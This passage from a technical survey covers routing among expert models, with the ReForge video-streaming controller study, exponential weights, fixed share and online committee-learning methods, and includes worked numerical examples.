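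On Humanity's Last Exam the losses were much larger, from 6.4 to 26.2 points. SharedTrunkNet was still the best at predicting which questions a given model would answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, SharedTrunkNet gave the first a higher probability 64% of the time on average, compared with at most 55% for the other routers and 50% for guessing.

Neither test includes the best single model on the same questions, so the losses don't show whether a router was still worth using. On Humanity's Last Exam, SharedTrunkNet and GraphRouter both scored 32.90%, although they work very differently. Both may have sent nearly every question to the same model, which would mean that the routers with the highest accuracy did little more than pick a single model.

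## Video-streaming controllers on unfamiliar networks, and weights that keep learning

A test of routers for video streaming compares them with each expert used alone, on both familiar and new data. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A program called a controller uses recent download speeds and the buffer, which is the video downloaded but not yet played, to pick the bitrate of the next chunk. A chunk with a higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but takes longer to download, and the video stalls if the buffer runs out before the chunk arrives.

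*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) uses five controllers as experts. Pensieve, Merina and PaMoE are neural networks that learned by trial and error on simulated connections. RobustMPC has no trained parameters. It predicts the download speed and searches over the bitrates of the next three chunks. FDASH follows fuzzy-logic rules about the buffer.

The score for each chunk is its quality of experience (QoE):

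QoE = bitrate − 4.3 × seconds of stalling − size of the change in bitrate

Bitrates are in megabits per second (Mbps). Moving from 1.85 to 2.85 Mbps with a half-second stall scores 2.85 − 2.15 − 1 = −0.30, while staying at 1.85 without a stall scores 1.85. A router's regret on a dataset is the best single expert's average QoE minus the router's.

### Two routers built from the same five datasets

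Both routers pick one expert before each chunk, and both rely on five datasets of recorded network speeds, which He and Liu call 3G. One router is a policy of two fuzzy rules, which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote after reading tables of each expert's performance on these datasets. The policy uses Pensieve if the average speed over the last five chunks is "not very high" and Merina if it is "very high". The grade for "not very high" is 1 up to 5.5 Mbps and falls to 0 at 7.5 Mbps, while the grade for "very high" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. At 6 Mbps the grades are 0.75 and 0.25, so the policy picks Pensieve.

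The other router is a gate with 357 parameters. It predicts each expert's total QoE over the rest of the video and picks the expert with the highest prediction. Its inputs are the recent speed and its variability, the buffer and its last change, and the number of chunks left. It was trained on 9.6 million decisions from runs in which each expert played whole videos alone. He and Liu prove that with exact predictions, such a gate would do at least as well as the best single expert on every dataset.

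### The ranking of the experts changed

The table shows average QoE on test data from the five training datasets and four unseen ones. Every method played the same 8,192 simulated videos on each dataset.

| Method | Training datasets | Norway3G | Lumos4G | Lumos5G | Solis Wi-Fi | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.584 | −0.465 | 2.291 | 1.179 | 1.767 | 1.410 |
| Merina | 1.572 | −0.224 | 2.242 | 1.583 | 1.623 | 1.454 |
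| PaMoE | 1.573 | −0.130 | 1.698 | 1.051 | 1.139 | 1.291 |
| RobustMPC | 1.368 | −0.592 | 2.766 | 3.808 | 2.156 | 1.664 |
| FDASH | 1.342 | −4.983 | −3.823 | 4.026 | −13.481 | −1.284 |
| Language-model policy | 1.583 | −0.465 | 2.336 | 1.433 | 1.626 | 1.427 |
| Trained gate | 1.548 | −0.495 | 1.818 | 3.763 | 0.638 | 1.496 |
| Best expert for each dataset | 1.587 | −0.130 | 2.766 | 4.026 | 2.156 | 1.861 |

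On the training datasets, the policy chose Pensieve for 93% of chunks, and its regret was at most about 0.01. Routing could add almost nothing, since the best expert for each dataset scored only 0.003 more than Pensieve.

The gate's regret on these datasets was between 0.01 and 0.08. All ten training runs produced gates that did worse than Pensieve, and more accurate predictions did not improve the gates' choices. The typical prediction error was about 57 QoE points for the rest of a video, whereas Pensieve and Merina differ by only about 0.4 points over a whole video. Most of the error probably comes from differences in connection speed, so reducing it would not necessarily help the gate distinguish between the experts.

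Neither router consistently chose the best expert on the unseen datasets. The policy can choose only Pensieve or Merina, neither of which was the best on any of these datasets, and its regret reached 2.59 on Lumos5G. The gate used RobustMPC for 84% of chunks on Lumos5G and had a regret of 0.26, but its regret was 0.95 on Lumos4G and 1.52 on Solis Wi-Fi. On Solis Wi-Fi, the gate scored lower than four of the five experts used alone, so it probably gave some chunks to FDASH, which scored −13.5.

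He and Liu conclude that a fixed router learns the experts' ranking from its training data and performs worse wherever that ranking changes. RobustMPC was the second-worst expert on the training datasets but had the highest average on the unseen ones, and nothing in the training data would have led either router to prefer it. He and Liu describe the gate's success on Lumos5G as extrapolation rather than something it had learned.

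RobustMPC is a demanding baseline, because nobody could have known from the training data that it would do best. Someone choosing an expert by its training results would have picked Pensieve, which averaged 1.410 over all nine datasets, slightly less than either router. He and Liu did not test averaging the experts' bitrates or taking a vote among them. Picking an expert at random for each video would average only 0.907, because FDASH fails badly on some networks.

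### How far the diagnosis reaches

The unseen datasets came with new networks and a new video, whose chunks were 3.3 to 9.2 times larger than the training video's at the same bitrate level. RobustMPC accounts for chunk sizes when it plans, which may have helped it adapt. On another unseen set of network recordings, combined with the original video, the three trained controllers stayed within 0.013 of one another and all beat RobustMPC. Those networks were also closer in speed to the training networks, averaging 7.6 Mbps compared with 477 Mbps for Lumos5G, so the results don't separate the effect of the video from that of the network.

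The gate's results on unseen datasets come from a single training run. On the training datasets, gates from different runs differed by up to 0.06, and they could differ more on unfamiliar networks. There is more evidence about the written policies. He and Liu had three language models write nine policies and tested them on seven unseen datasets. On average, none beat Pensieve by more than 0.01, while RobustMPC beat it by 0.54.

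### Revising the rules after deployment

ReForge revises the policy when a new network appears. The controller plays 16 videos on that network using the current rules, and a simulator replays the same conditions with each expert. The language model reads the results and rewrites the rules. The new rules take effect only if average QoE rises by at least 0.01 in simulation and no dataset's score falls more than 0.01 below its earlier best.

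After revisions based on Lumos4G, the router sent very fast connections to RobustMPC instead of Merina. This change also raised QoE on Lumos5G from 1.43 to 3.76 before the router had been exposed to that network. After all four new networks had been added, the average over the nine datasets was 1.794, up from 1.427, and the score on the original five had barely changed.

Most of this gain did not depend on the language model. When He and Liu replaced it with a search that tries random changes to the rules, the average still reached 1.771, which preserved 94% of the improvement. Both versions used measurements from the new networks and a test that protected performance on the old ones.

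Retraining the gate on the same measurements worked less well. All 24 retrained gates failed the test because each lowered QoE too much on at least one of the original datasets. Deploying them anyway reduced average QoE on those datasets from 1.548 to 1.436 and left the overall average at 1.518, still below that of RobustMPC alone.

### Exponential weights

Weights can also change after every prediction, without any retraining. The standard rule, called exponential weights or Hedge, starts with equal weights. Once the losses ℓₖ are known, it multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the loss grows, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

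wₖ ← wₖ exp(−ηℓₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−ηℓⱼ)

The learning rate η sets how strongly each loss affects the weights. Suppose η = 1, and in each of three rounds expert A has a loss of 1 and expert B has a loss of 0.

| After round | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Picking an expert before each round, with probability proportional to its weight, gives an expected total loss of 0.50 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.89, compared with 1.5 for equal weights. The total would stay below 1 even if the pattern continued forever.

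The system relearns these weights after every round, but they are otherwise the same as fixed learned weights. With log loss and η = 1, the update rule is the same as Bayes' rule for the domain posterior in DEMix, because exp(−ℓₖ) is then the probability that expert k assigned to the text.

The guarantee for exponential weights concerns regret over time, measured against the single expert with the lowest total loss in hindsight. For losses between 0 and 1 over T rounds, the expected regret is at most

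(ln K)/η + ηT/2

The first term is large when η is small, because the weights move away from bad experts slowly. A large η makes the second term large, because the weights change too much after a single loss. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the best choice is η = √(2 ln K / T), which gives a bound of √(2T ln K). With five experts, this bound is 0.18 per round over 100 rounds and 0.018 per round over 10,000. If T is unknown, η can shrink over time, and *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) gives a bound of 4√(T ln K) for a version that does this.

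The bound holds for any sequence of losses, so unlike the guarantees for trained gates, it doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones. But it only guarantees performance close to that of the best single expert over the whole period. If that expert is poor, or if different experts are best at different times, a system can have low regret and still perform badly.

### When the best expert changes

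Suppose A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0 in each of 100 rounds, and then their losses swap. Under exponential weights with η = 1, A's weight has fallen to about 10⁻⁴⁴ by the time of the swap, and it takes another 100 rounds to get back to one half.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a method called fixed share. After each update, the experts give up a small fraction α of their weight and divide it equally. If vₖ is the weight from the exponential rule, the new weight, in the form used by *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012), is

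wₖ = (1 − α)vₖ + α/K

Mancini and colleagues used the same mixing formula to soften the weights of their image classifiers. Here it keeps every expert's weight at or above α/K. With two experts and α = 0.02, A's weight settles at about 0.016 during the first 100 rounds. Over the four rounds after the swap, it rises to 0.05, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.54, so A has the larger weight after four rounds instead of 101. But if the swap never comes, the weight left on A adds 0.016 to the loss in every round.

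Fixed share is compared with a sequence of experts that changes k times and uses the best expert in each stretch. For losses of at most 1 per round, Herbster and Warmuth also give a related algorithm whose extra loss over the best such sequence does not depend on the number of rounds, but grows in proportion to k log K + k log(L/k), where L is the total loss of that sequence. Each change of expert therefore adds to this extra loss, and a distribution that changes every few rounds leaves little time to benefit from the new weights.

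Fixed share works best when α matches how often the best expert changes, but that rate is usually unknown in advance. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) mentions AdaNormalHedge, a 2015 method by Luo and Schapire that has no such parameters to set.

### The feedback these rules need

Both exponential weights and fixed share require every expert's loss soon after each prediction. The influenza ensembles also refit their weights to recent errors, but the true number of admissions arrives up to three weeks after the forecast, and the best model may have changed by then. A deployed image classifier may never receive the correct label.

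A streaming service gets feedback within seconds, but only for the bitrate it used. It can compensate by dividing the chosen expert's loss by the probability of choosing that expert and counting the others' losses as zero. If the system picks expert A 10% of the time and A has a loss of 1, it records a loss of 10 when it picks A and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The estimates are right on average but noisy. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives a bound whose second term depends on the squares of the recorded losses, and with these estimates the regret bound grows by a factor of about √K, or 2.2 for five experts.

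A further problem in streaming is that each choice affects later losses. An expert that picks a high bitrate can score well on one chunk while draining the buffer, and the stall then counts against whichever expert the system uses next. The bounds above don't account for this. He and Liu avoid both problems by replaying whole videos with every expert, which requires knowing the network's capacity throughout. Their simulator has that information, but a real service would have to estimate it from download logs.

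### Two experts that swap reliability

Recent losses can also be combined with a gate that reads the input. Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, tested this on a small artificial problem with four experts that add random noise to their answers. One expert starts reliable and another very noisy, and they swap noise levels at step 500 of 1,000. The other two have moderate noise throughout.

The ordinary gate is a linear softmax that continues to train after the swap. The modified gate multiplies each expert's score by that expert's precision, which is one divided by a running average of its squared error. At each step, the new average is 95% of the old average plus 5% of the latest squared error.

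| Condition | Ordinary gate, final loss | Gate scaled by precision, final loss |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| Swap at step 500 | 0.154 | 0.073 |

The precisions of the two experts crossed within 20 steps of the swap and had nearly exchanged values after 100. Wong argues that training alone cannot repair the ordinary gate, because a high loss can mean either that an expert is unsuited to the input or that it has become unreliable in general. But the run ended 500 steps after the swap, which is too early to tell whether the ordinary gate would have recovered.

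The experiment probably tests how well the gate tracks one good expert rather than how well it routes by input. The reliable expert's precision of about 13.5 corresponds to a squared error of 0.074, almost exactly the modified gate's final loss, so the gate seems to have given that expert nearly all the weight on every input. Exponential weights or fixed share might have done as well without using the input, but Wong did not compare the gate with them or with equal weights.

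Multiplying the scores by precision can also lower a reliable expert's weight, which is the opposite of the intended effect. For example, multiplying a score of −0.5 by a precision of 13.5 lowers it to −6.75 and removes almost all of the expert's weight. Adding the logarithm of the precision to the score would avoid this, because it multiplies the expert's weight by its precision before rescaling.

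### Learning the best committee

An equal vote among experts can be more accurate than any one of them. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. But if their accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best expert alone. Exponential weights have a guarantee only relative to the best single expert, which is right 70% of the time in the first example.

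*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) proves regret bounds against the best committee instead. Its method for equally weighted votes, Successive Expert Elimination, starts with all N experts and estimates each one's accuracy from scored answers. It removes the weakest experts once the estimates are precise enough to show that they don't improve the vote. The method's regret grows at most in proportion to N log(T)/ε², where ε is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two experts.

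That bound is too loose to be useful when experts are similar. With 20 experts, ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 1.8 million, although the regret can't exceed 10,000. In a simulation with 20 such experts, the measured regret was 546. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the method found the best committee of three from a pool of five language models, with an accuracy of 81.0%.

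A second method gives the experts unequal votes. In each round it computes the best weights from optimistic estimates of the experts' accuracies, which are raised most for experts with few scored answers. Its regret grows at most in proportion to √(NT log T), which does not depend on ε. When there are two possible answers and the experts' errors are independent, the best weight for an expert with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). The experts with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% then get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the strongest expert always outvotes the other two.

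Both guarantees assume that all questions come from one distribution, so that each expert's accuracy stays the same. Neither method uses the content of the question. After a shift, Successive Expert Elimination could not bring back an expert it had removed, even if that expert had become the best.
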